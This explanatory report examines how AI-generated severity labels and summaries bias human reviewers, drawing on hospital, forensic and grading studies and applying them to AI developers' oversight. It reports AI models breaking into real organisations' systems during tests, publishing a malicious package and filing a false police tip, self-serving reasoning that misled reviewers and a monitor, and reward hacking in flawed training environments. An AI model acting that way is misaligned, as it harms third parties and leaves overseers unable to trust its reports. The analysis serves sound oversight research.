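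In experiment 4, participants playing for money without AI got 27% of questions right, declined to answer 39% and got about 34% wrong, losing less than a cent per question on average. Those who saw the AI's answers got 14% right, declined 7% and got about 79% wrong, losing around 6.5 cents per question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who believes that a chatbot gets most film trivia right has little reason to decline, so their trust could have been reasonable even though it made them less accurate. We also can't tell from the experiments whether people lose their doubts as readily when an AI is usually right. But the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Accuracy fell, so some participants must have given up answers they would have got right alone.

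None of the experiments involved escalation, so applying their results to a safety queue is an extrapolation. It seems plausible, because reviewers often escalate when they admit they are unsure. A reviewer who can't tell whether a transcript shows security research or preparation for an attack should usually pass it to someone who can, because the reviewer will often put the chance that the case is severe above the 10% threshold in the earlier example.

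Reviewers can use a low label to resolve their doubts about a case. For example, a model might rate 100 severe cases as low. Without the label, reviewers would recognise 30 as severe, be unsure about 40 and think the other 30 harmless. If they escalate every case they are unsure about, 70 of the 100 go to a specialist. If the label leads them to judge nine-tenths of the unsure cases harmless, only 34 do, even if they don't change their minds about any case they felt sure of.

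A high label can also remove doubt and lead a reviewer to escalate a harmless case. That mistake is easier to correct because a specialist will review the escalated case, while usually nobody looks again at a case that a reviewer has closed. A first-pass label resembles experiment 4 more than the other experiments, since it appears whether or not the reviewer asks for it.

### A suspicion score and a student's marks

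A false high label can do lasting harm when the person who sees it also makes the final decision. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) asked 214 university teachers to mark the same student paper on online education. Each teacher first saw a report from an invented detection program that put the share of AI-written text at 7% or 87%. For half of each group, the report also highlighted four stock phrases in red, with wording that suggested they needed review.

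Without highlighting, the average mark was 73 out of 100 with the low score and 61 with the high one. With highlighting, the averages were 72 and 52. Teachers who saw the high score also said they were more likely to ask for revisions or make the student explain how they had written the paper.

Some of the drop could be defensible, since a teacher who thinks a machine wrote the paper may reasonably give it less credit for originality. But without highlighting, the teachers' rating of its logical structure also fell, from 4.5 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, although a paper's structure is the same whoever wrote it. This looks like framing, where a label about one question changes how the reader judges others.

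The effect of highlighting suggests that explanations can mislead reviewers. Highlighting made almost no difference to the mark when the score was low, but took off another nine points when the score was high. In the Milan mammogram study, by contrast, heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong ratings, possibly because a radiologist can look at the highlighted spot and see healthy tissue, while a teacher can't tell who wrote a stock phrase by rereading it. An explanation attached to a safety label might likewise help or mislead, depending on whether the transcript contains anything to check it against.

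There are several reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Few detection reports are as extreme as 7% or 87%, and fewer than one in ten of the teachers had used such software before. The study had no group without a report, so part of the gap may have come from the low score reassuring teachers. The teachers also reported what they would do, not what they had done to a real student. Du and colleagues removed 18 of the 232 original responses, apparently including some from teachers who were sure that AI had written the paper but still rated it highly. Those teachers held a coherent view and had resisted the label's influence, but 18 people are too few to account for a gap of 12 to 20 points.

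### The errors that labels remove and add

The emergency department study suggests that a good label reduces missed critical illness and unnecessary urgency. The advertisement study suggests that findings can keep a tired reviewer looking. Labels add errors mostly by leading people to act on false alarms, as the teachers did, or to settle doubtful cases they should have escalated.

The evidence for the benefits of AI labels comes from real work without random assignment, while the clearest evidence for the harms comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately made the label wrong or meaningless. Those experiments measure how bad labels affect people, but not how often bad labels occur in practice. A company therefore can't weigh the benefits against the harms by comparing effect sizes. It needs to know how often its own labels are wrong on severe cases, and what its reviewers would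 have done with those cases without the labels.

Labels may also make different reviewers miss the same things. In the advertisement study, the two reviewers working without findings agreed only slightly more than chance, while those who saw the findings agreed fairly well. Reviewers who judge cases differently can catch each other's mistakes, but if a severe case carries a low label and no finding to dispute, a second reviewer who sees the same screen may close it as readily as the first.

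## AI-sorted safety signals at AI developers

Most of the evidence so far comes from hospitals and experiments, and the argument about AI pre-triage depends on that evidence also applying to AI oversight. Three cases that became public in 2026 give some idea of where AI developers lose safety signals. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and nobody noticed for months. OpenAI reviewed and banned the ChatGPT account of someone who later carried out a mass shooting, but did not tell the police. A Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. A wrong label could have contributed to any of these failures, but so could an overly narrow search, a slow queue or a high threshold for action.

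### Break-ins that nobody noticed

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The target is fictional, and the model is supposed to have no internet access. In some exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, a misconfiguration left the internet connection open, and models attacked real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 copied user data from a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Those systems apparently all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems.

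Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the three incidents until July, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search that followed. Staff began on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At a minute per run, one person would have needed more than a working year to read them all, and a minute is far too short, because the runs that went wrong each contained 10 to 34 hours of work by the model. People could hardly have found these cases so quickly without software to sort the runs.

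Searching quickly reduced coverage. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents soon, so it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides what to open and what to look for. In September, Anthropic reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

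This was a filtering failure, more basic than a low severity rating. The search hadn't covered the January transcript, so even a reviewer who distrusted every label could not have caught it. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agent read the transcript and judged it harmless.

An earlier filter had let all four incidents through. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample large enough to measure a common problem can easily miss a rare one. If the sample had covered 5% of transcripts, each of the three incidents confined to a single run would have had a 5% chance of being included. The Opus 4.7 incident, which took place over four runs, would have had about a 19% chance of appearing at least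 once, and the automated review would still have had to recognise it.

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including the logs of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and training runs. The first stage checked only whether a model might have been online. Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts that this stage had picked out and judged how serious the actions in them were. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

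Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also alike, since they all came from the same partner's exercises, and Anthropic knew about them when it planned the search. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that few similar break-ins remain in those transcripts, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of harm.

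Having Claude review Claude also carries some risk. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. But the wider search caught the incident, so the weakness doesn't affect every use of Claude as a reviewer.

### A first account that relied on the model's word

People acted quickly once they knew about the first three incidents, and Anthropic notified the affected organisations within four days of starting the search. But the company later judged that it had misread what kind of problem it had found.

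In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, and the models' written reasoning often described what they found as a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were attacking fictional targets. By the end of August, it described the incidents as a failure of operational security that also involved two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic called the conduct misaligned and said that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said".

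The model's reasoning worked much like a first-pass label. These transcripts alternate between reasoning and actions, so someone reading the Mythos 5 log repeatedly sees the claim that everything is simulated, right beside the evidence against it. The repeated claim makes an attempt to publish malware look like a move in a game.

Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5's reasoning fitted the evidence by showing each command output from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs only three times, in about 1% of its actions. The model could read the evidence correctly, but seldom did so once it had formed a belief about where it was.

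The researchers also restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it kept acting outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the added signs. If it had kept going only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have stopped it more often.

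The belief did matter, though. When the output included a line explicitly identifying the machine as a live host on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the route it had planned, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The July explanation therefore had some basis but was incomplete.

Opus 4.7 gave a different explanation, which was even easier to overturn. Its reasoning openly described the company it was attacking as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether the model had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model admitted every time that it did not. Someone who read only the transcript would have seen the confident assumption but not how easily follow-up questions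 overturned it.

This is the clearest example of framing in the three cases, although the frame came from the model under investigation and not from a triage system. The frame probably wasn't the only reason for the first account. Anthropic attributes the weak analysis partly to its wish to publish quickly, and any company may find it easier to admit that it configured a test badly than that its model behaved badly. The July post also contained much of the contrary evidence. It quoted Mythos 5's remark that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and observed that a human participant would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise. Anthropic had seen the evidence and given it too little weight, which looks more like anchoring than a failure to search.

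Anthropic still trusts what its models say about themselves, in their written reasoning and their answers to follow-up questions, more than its other sources of evidence, because researchers have the most experience interpreting it. The other methods also depend on models. Much of the September analysis used AI graders to classify outputs, and staff couldn't check every grade by hand. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons, such as replays with and without added evidence, more than any single percentage. If a grader is too strict in both conditions, the difference between the two results can still be roughly right.

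### Warnings that people dismissed

Anthropic's August post describes people overruling a correct warning from an automated system. Much of a model's training uses *environments*, which are automatically scored practice tasks. In a flawed environment, a model can get a high score by cheating, and Anthropic has evidence that a model trained on many flawed environments becomes willing to take harmful actions to succeed. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, and a person decides whether each one is flawed.

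By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and cheating and misconfigurations were arising faster than it could filter or fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed flags on flawed environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

The first problem is limited capacity, like a queue in which severe cases wait too long. The second occurs at the final step, when a person sees a case and its high label and decides not to act. These reviewers trusted the label too little, an error called disuse, which is the opposite of automation bias.

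Anthropic doesn't say why they did so. Frequent false alarms are a likely reason, because the company plans to make the monitors more precise as well as tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag. The rarity of real faults is a less likely reason, because during a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and put them back into use only after fixing them. A reviewer of those environments had many real faults to find, unlike one looking for a single break-in among thousands of runs.

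These dismissals may have had effects beyond the training tasks. Anthropic suspects that its imperfect quality control contributed to the break-ins, but it has not shown this.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Later in the month of the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence about the perpetrator's use of ChatGPT (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and OpenAI had sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but didn't contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for doing so.

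The system picked out this account and people looked at it, so filtering did not fail. There is also no sign that the account waited too long in a queue, because the ban came about eight months before the shooting. Nothing public shows that a label anchored the reviewers. O'Leary doesn't mention a severity score or say what the reviewers could see besides the user's activity.

The remaining issue is the threshold for action. In June the attack was still about eight months away, so reviewers may well have been right that nothing was imminent. If so, even a perfect reading of the conversations, without a label influencing it, would have led to the same decision under the same rule. An emergency department can focus on the next few hours because a patient who gets worse can come back, but a company that bans a user may not get another chance to assess them.

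OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. According to O'Leary, they now allow for someone posing an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. A made-up example shows how much such a change can matter. Suppose each of these details appears, independently of the others, in 60% of flagged conversations with people who are planning violence and 10% of those with people who aren't.

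| Rule for telling the police | Dangerous users referred | Harmless users referred |
|---|---|---|
| All three details | 22% | 0.1% |
| At least two | 65% | 2.8% |
| At least one | 94% | 27% |

The strictest rule misses most dangerous users even if reviewers apply it perfectly. The loosest rule catches nearly all of them but leads to police reports on more than a quarter of harmless users. Because harmless users would greatly outnumber dangerous ones, most reports could be false even under the middle rule. O'Leary presents the decision as a balance between public safety and users' privacy, and improving how reviewers read could not remove that conflict.

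O'Leary also writes that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if the company discovered it today. This judgement was made in hindsight, like those of the clinicians who reviewed children's charts knowing that the hospital had admitted every child. Assessing whether the old threshold was unreasonable would require knowing how many other accounts looked just as worrying in 2025 and led to nothing, and O'Leary gives no figure.

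One filter did fail later, OpenAI's system for detecting people who open a new account after a ban. The company discovered the perpetrator's second account only after the authorities had publicly named the perpetrator, and then gave the account to the police. O'Leary doesn't say whether the second account contained anything alarming. OpenAI promised to improve this system and to periodically reassess the thresholds for its automated detection.

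Banning an account and referring its user to the police also call for different judgements. A novelist could flagrantly break the rules on violent content and be no danger to anyone, while a person planning an attack might ask only innocent-looking questions. A single severity score would be a poor guide to both decisions, and a reviewer who sees a high score might feel that banning the account has dealt with the problem.

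### The false murder tip

In an automated test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model filled in the form, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of the killer. The test's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

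Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites the television station 6abc. The company told the police on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If both dates are right, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

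Most of the delay was therefore a failure of filtering or ordering. Either nothing flagged the transcript for most of that time, or something did and it then waited to be read. Framing and the threshold for action can explain little of the delay unless someone saw the transcript earlier and set it aside.

A monitor could plausibly miss a case like this. The log would show a model opening a page, filling in a form and pressing "submit", and harmless runs of the same test could contain the same steps. The action was harmful because of what the form was for and because the statement was false. A monitor that checked whether the model had obeyed its instructions might have found nothing wrong, unless it counted a false tip as destructive.

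A severity rating could also have put the case too far down the queue. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It describes the real-world impact of all the cases in the report as minimal, and the behaviour as much less severe than the break-ins. That may be a fair ranking, but a less severe case can be more urgent. A false lead in a murder case can waste more of an investigator's time every day that it stands, so someone needs to hear about it quickly. A queue sorted by severity alone would put it behind older, more severe cases whose harm is already over.

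The police never acted on the tip. It was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the department. The spam label helped spare the investigators a false lead, but it also helped hide the problem from the people most likely to complain to Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

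### METR's judgement of the monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, partly because the company monitors how its staff use them. Much of this monitoring happens after the fact. A Claude model reads records of what other models did and flags suspicious actions, and a second stage filters the flags. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument for METR, which had its own reasons to doubt it.

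Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

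This is expert opinion, not a measured miss rate. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions during that process. If anything, this power makes the review's unfavourable parts more credible.

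By their reasoning, monitoring will also become more important over time. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do much harm in secret, it will rise as they become more capable, unless the monitoring or the models' conduct also improves.

### How far the hospital evidence carries over

No public evidence from these cases shows a reviewer closing a severe case because a model had rated it low. This is only weak evidence against the premise that labels shift reviewers' judgement, because AI developers seldom publish what their reviewers saw, and a case closed for that reason would be among the least likely to come to light. Several of the signals were lost before any reviewer saw them, which suggests that a study of reviewers alone would miss much of the problem.

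The volume of cases helps to explain this. Kaiser Permanente's nurses triaged 5.3 million adult visits in five years. Anthropic's wider search covered about 90 times as many transcripts, and nearly all of them went no further than the first stage. The most reassuring hospital result therefore doesn't apply to transcripts. Undertriaged adults with severe illness waited only 8 minutes longer on average, but they were in departments where every patient eventually sees a clinician.

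Studies of anchoring also cover less of the problem when the volume is larger. They measure what doctors do with a patient in front of them, so they apply only to the cases that the filter passes on to a human.

Severe cases are also far rarer. About 31 in 1,000 adult visits at Kaiser involved a critical intervention, so a nurse who triages 30 patients in a shift will typically see one such patient. The four break-ins involved seven runs out of some 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. Even among the transcripts that Claude read in the second stage, those runs made up about 1 in 1.3 million. Other kinds of harm would add to the count, and the rate among users' conversations may be different. Still, a person who reviewed agent logs at random could spend a career without seeing a break-in. The lowest rate tested in the visual search experiments was 1 in 100, so they don't show how people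 perform at rates this low.

Hospitals also learn of their mistakes far more often than AI developers do. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed that a model had broken into their systems. The Philadelphia police didn't know about the tip, and OpenAI learned of the second Tumbler Ridge account from a name in the news. Without feedback on outcomes, reviewers have little chance to learn which low labels to distrust. A doctor's trust in a triage note rests on years of seeing how such patients turned out. Reviewers' trust in a model's label is likely to be less well founded, so the hospital studies may understate the danger.

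Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 from the same moment as often as it liked and change one piece of evidence at a time, whereas a hospital can't return a patient to the triage desk in their original condition. This makes errors much easier for AI developers to study than for hospitals once someone has found them, but it does little to help find them.

The effect of differences in expertise is harder to predict. Emergency nurses and doctors have long training and an established scale, while the people who review safety signals may have to judge violence, mental illness and computer intrusion, often without an agreed definition of "severe". O'Leary explains that OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases, which suggests that its general reviewers needed the help. In the mammogram experiments, inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions far more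 often than very experienced ones did, so novice reviewers might defer to a label more than hospital staff do. But the Anthropic reviewers who dismissed correct flags made the opposite mistake. The hospital evidence doesn't show which error will be more common at an AI developer, so each company would have to measure it among its own reviewers.

The model under review provides a running commentary on its own conduct, and this difference has the least precedent in medicine. Patients can also mislead, but they don't write the triage note. Claude does something close to that when it rates the safety of its own conversations for Anthropic. A model's commentary is also fluent and can continue through a transcript of nearly two thousand actions, with a new justification at each step.

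The commentary can also depend on who seems to be reading it. When Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos 5 during replays whether its actions might be doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when they described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. A sincere but biased explanation could still mislead a reviewer, because it reads just like an accurate one.

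This last difference weakens the hospital evidence, since no triage study measured anything like it, and also makes the worry greater. But as well as the commentary, a transcript records the commands the model ran and their results, which are the closest thing a reviewer has to vital signs. In the Mythos 5 incident, these records continued to indicate that the model was on the real internet after the model had dismissed that possibility in its reasoning.

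## Hiding or delaying the model's suggestion

The transcript of the Mythos 5 break-in contained both signs that the model was on the real internet and the model's claim that everything was simulated. A reviewer who read the signs before the claim might have weighed the two differently. Several designs for AI pre-triage apply this idea by delaying the model's opinion, restricting when it appears or hiding it from the reviewer altogether. All of them protect the reviewer's own reading, but they take more time or lose some of the model's good advice.

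### Recording a judgement first

In two-step review, the reviewer rates the case before seeing the model's label. This prevents the label from influencing the first reading and gives the company a record of what the reviewer thought without help, but the reviewer then has to reconsider cases that already seemed finished.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of delaying an AI's suggestions on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-ray images of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each image showed. An AI tool gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those scoring 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start. The other eight entered their answers first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could revise their answers. The study counted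 a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had previously labelled the image had identified it.

| | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| The same, for critical findings only | 67% | 65% |
| The same, for non-critical findings only | 76% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
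| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The gap in overall agreement is only two points because 93% of the possible findings were absent, and both the radiologists and the AI left most of those unmarked. The six-point gap on flagged findings is more informative. The flag's effect is clearest near the 60% threshold. One-step radiologists marked the finding 20% of the time when the AI's confidence was between 55% and 59%, and 48% of the time when it was between 60% and 65%. For two-step radiologists, the rate rose only from 25% to 40%. Such a small difference in confidence can hardly justify a 28-point jump, so the one-step group was probably reacting to the flag as well as to the X-ray.

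Radiologists who assessed a case before seeing the AI's output agreed less with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Hiding the output at first made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad.

They also seldom changed their minds. The eight radiologists revised 70 of their 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. In effect, they did the task without the AI, even though its accuracy alone, 94%, was higher than either group's. In the Milan mammogram study, by contrast, radiologists gave up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one about a third of the time. The veterinary radiologists may have found it tedious to reopen their answers because they had 33 per image, while the Milan radiologists had only one rating to reconsider.

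Fogliato and colleagues also asked the radiologists when they would want a colleague's opinion. When one-step radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for two-step radiologists. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. These estimates are imprecise, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. A radiologist in this position closely resembles a reviewer who finds a transcript alarming despite its low label. Two-step review might help that reviewer keep a correct judgement but make them less likely to ask anyone else about it. A company could send every disagreement of this kind to a second reader rather than leave the choice to the reviewer.

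The order barely mattered for critical findings, which need immediate care. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the veterinary radiologists put more effort into these. This result may not carry over to safety signals, because the radiologists knew from a finding's name that it was critical. A reviewer who opens a transcript doesn't know in advance whether it contains something critical, and the label may be the best available clue. The researchers also added this comparison after seeing the results.

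Two-step review took no longer on average than one-step review, at about 190 seconds per image in both groups, but it felt slower. When asked whether the AI had sped them up, two-step radiologists gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for one-step radiologists. The trial could easily have missed a real difference in time because it had only 19 participants, whose working speeds varied widely.

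### Doctors who saw the AI first

A trial with 70 American doctors gives more support to showing the AI's opinion at the start. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave the doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, based on real patients, with a customised GPT-4. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group pasted each case into the system and could use its analysis from the start. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and had to either keep or revise their answers.

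The AI-first doctors scored 85% on average. The AI-second doctors scored 75% on their own and 82% after using the AI, though part of that gain may come from taking a second look at the case. The three-point gap between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first. But AI-first doctors scored 8.9% better (confidence interval 1.1% to 16%) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers that would affect a patient.

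Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these doctors revised their answers. In the AI-second group, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. All 14 doctors who typed nothing to the AI beyond the required material still changed an answer. One likely reason is that the AI gave the doctors a table comparing its diagnoses with their own, with the differences marked and criticisms of both, while the veterinary radiologists saw only scores and flags. A reviewer of safety signals might likewise reconsider more readily after reading "the agent deleted the log after sending the file" than after reading "severity 8".

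The trial is a poor test of protection against bad advice, because the AI did well on these cases, averaging 87% by itself, and nobody planted errors in its output. Everett and colleagues call the study exploratory and designed it to detect a 10-point difference between the two orders, not a 3-point one.

### The AI that copied the doctor

In the AI-second group, the AI was supposed to give an independent opinion. The study's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), quotes the instruction telling the model to analyse the patient's case "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". But the text the model received already included the doctor's answers.

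After noticing suspicious transcripts, the researchers took a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group, and compared the AI's diagnoses with the first answers from doctors in the AI-second group. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given the doctor's answers, and in 3% when it hadn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. If the AI had worked independently, having the doctor's answers should have made no difference.

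This is anchoring in reverse, with the model's answer shifting toward the doctor's. The sample is small and the analysis was done after the fact, but a gap of about 14 cases to 1 is hard to attribute to chance. The shift also offers another explanation for the better decisions in the AI-first group, whose doctors got an independent opinion. When a system has already read a doctor's answer, its agreement makes the doctor more confident but adds no evidence.

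A company can keep a reviewer's judgement from influencing the model's rating by having the model rate the case before the reviewer opens it, or in a separate session without the reviewer's notes. Most first-pass labels already meet one of these conditions. The risk returns if a reviewer types a tentative judgement into a chat window and asks the same model to check it.

### Suggestions on request, after a wait or after the evidence

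A *cognitive forcing function* is an interface step that interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. One design hid the AI's suggestion until the participant clicked to see it. A second had participants answer before seeing the suggestion, then let them revise their answer. A third made them wait 30 seconds, supposedly for the AI to process the image. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, or had no AI.

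The simulated AI identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. When it was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With cognitive forcing, they followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. This was a large improvement, but people with no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

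Forcing also failed to raise overall accuracy. Participants found the right ingredient in 57% of all questions with forcing and 56% with the AI but no forcing, compared with 42% for people with no AI. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a delay to a button. People also tended to give lower trust and preference ratings to the designs under which they best resisted the AI's mistakes.

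In a safety queue, some reviewers might never press the button that reveals the model's suggestion and so lose its help, while others might press it every time out of habit. In the film trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could choose whether to consult the AI did so on most questions. A compulsory wait is harder to evade, but it helps only if reviewers use the time to read, and 30 seconds for each of the 10,089 conversations in the earlier example adds up to 84 hours.

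A simpler change is to put the model's summary below the material it summarises. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *First Impressions* with 278 people and four Amazon products. Participants saw the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and finally whichever they had not yet seen. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each stage. The researchers made the summaries clearly positive or negative, so that a summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

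People were harder to sway with an AI summary after they had read the reviews. In the fitted model, the summary moved their attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews, but only 0.4 when it came after. The reviews moved people by about the same amount in either order, so people who read the summary first could still learn from the reviews.

That second result is encouraging, but it depends on people reading the evidence, which the experiment put in front of them. A reviewer with hundreds of cases waiting may stop at the summary. Participants were also poor at noticing the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had influenced them more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases. A company therefore can't learn how much its labels influence reviewers by asking them.

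### Revealing the evidence in stages

Forensic scientists have a stricter version of two-step review. In *linear sequential unmasking*, a fingerprint examiner first studies the print from the crime scene and records its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure also limits which changes the examiner may make afterwards and requires them to be recorded. Without these rules, an examiner could quietly rewrite the first analysis to match the suspect's print.

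Such care is needed because context can change what experts conclude from the same evidence. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which researchers led fingerprint examiners to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints. A confession may be good evidence of guilt, but it doesn't show whether two prints match.

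An expanded version of the method applies to any evidence, not only comparisons. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with the actual data, then receive other relevant information in an order based on how biasing, objective and relevant it is. A handwriting expert would examine the disputed document before seeing the suspect's writing. Experts should never receive information that is irrelevant to the task.

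*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes an Oregon case from April 2024 in which the judge excluded evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions. The second examiner had known those conclusions before starting. Dror also points out that sharing information between experts can make a court count it twice. If a DNA analyst knows that an eyewitness picked out the suspect, the identification can reach the court once through the eyewitness and again through the analyst's opinion. A reviewer makes the same mistake by letting a model's label influence how they read a transcript and then counting the label as separate evidence.

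With an agent transcript, staged disclosure would show the reviewer the commands and their results first, then the agent's written reasoning, and finally the first-pass label with its explanation. The reviewer would record a judgement after each stage. Anthropic's analysis of the Mythos 5 incident suggests this could help, since copies of the model that saw only single command outputs usually recognised that the system was real. Nobody seems to have tested whether human reviewers would benefit in the same way.

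The main drawback of hiding or delaying the model's suggestion is that it can be hard to do in practice. *Decision-making at the crime scene* says it is unclear how investigators could follow the method when examining a crime scene. Long transcripts pose a similar problem, because a person who reads 34 hours of an agent's work without guidance will miss things even if the model hasn't influenced them. A company could compromise by having the model mark which passages to read without showing its severity ratings. The reviewer would still depend on the model to pick the right passages, but would judge them without knowing how it rated them. The agent's reasoning can also contain evidence, such as a stated plan to deceive, so the company should delay showing it to the reviewer rather than withhold it entirely.

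### Two blind readers and a third

A company can also have two reviewers rate each case without ever seeing the label or each other's rating, and have a third person settle any disagreement. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, used this procedure to determine the correct triage level for 236 patients at a Hong Kong hospital. Two nurses with more than ten years' experience saw only what the original triage nurse had recorded, except for the chosen level, and a third senior nurse decided where they differed.

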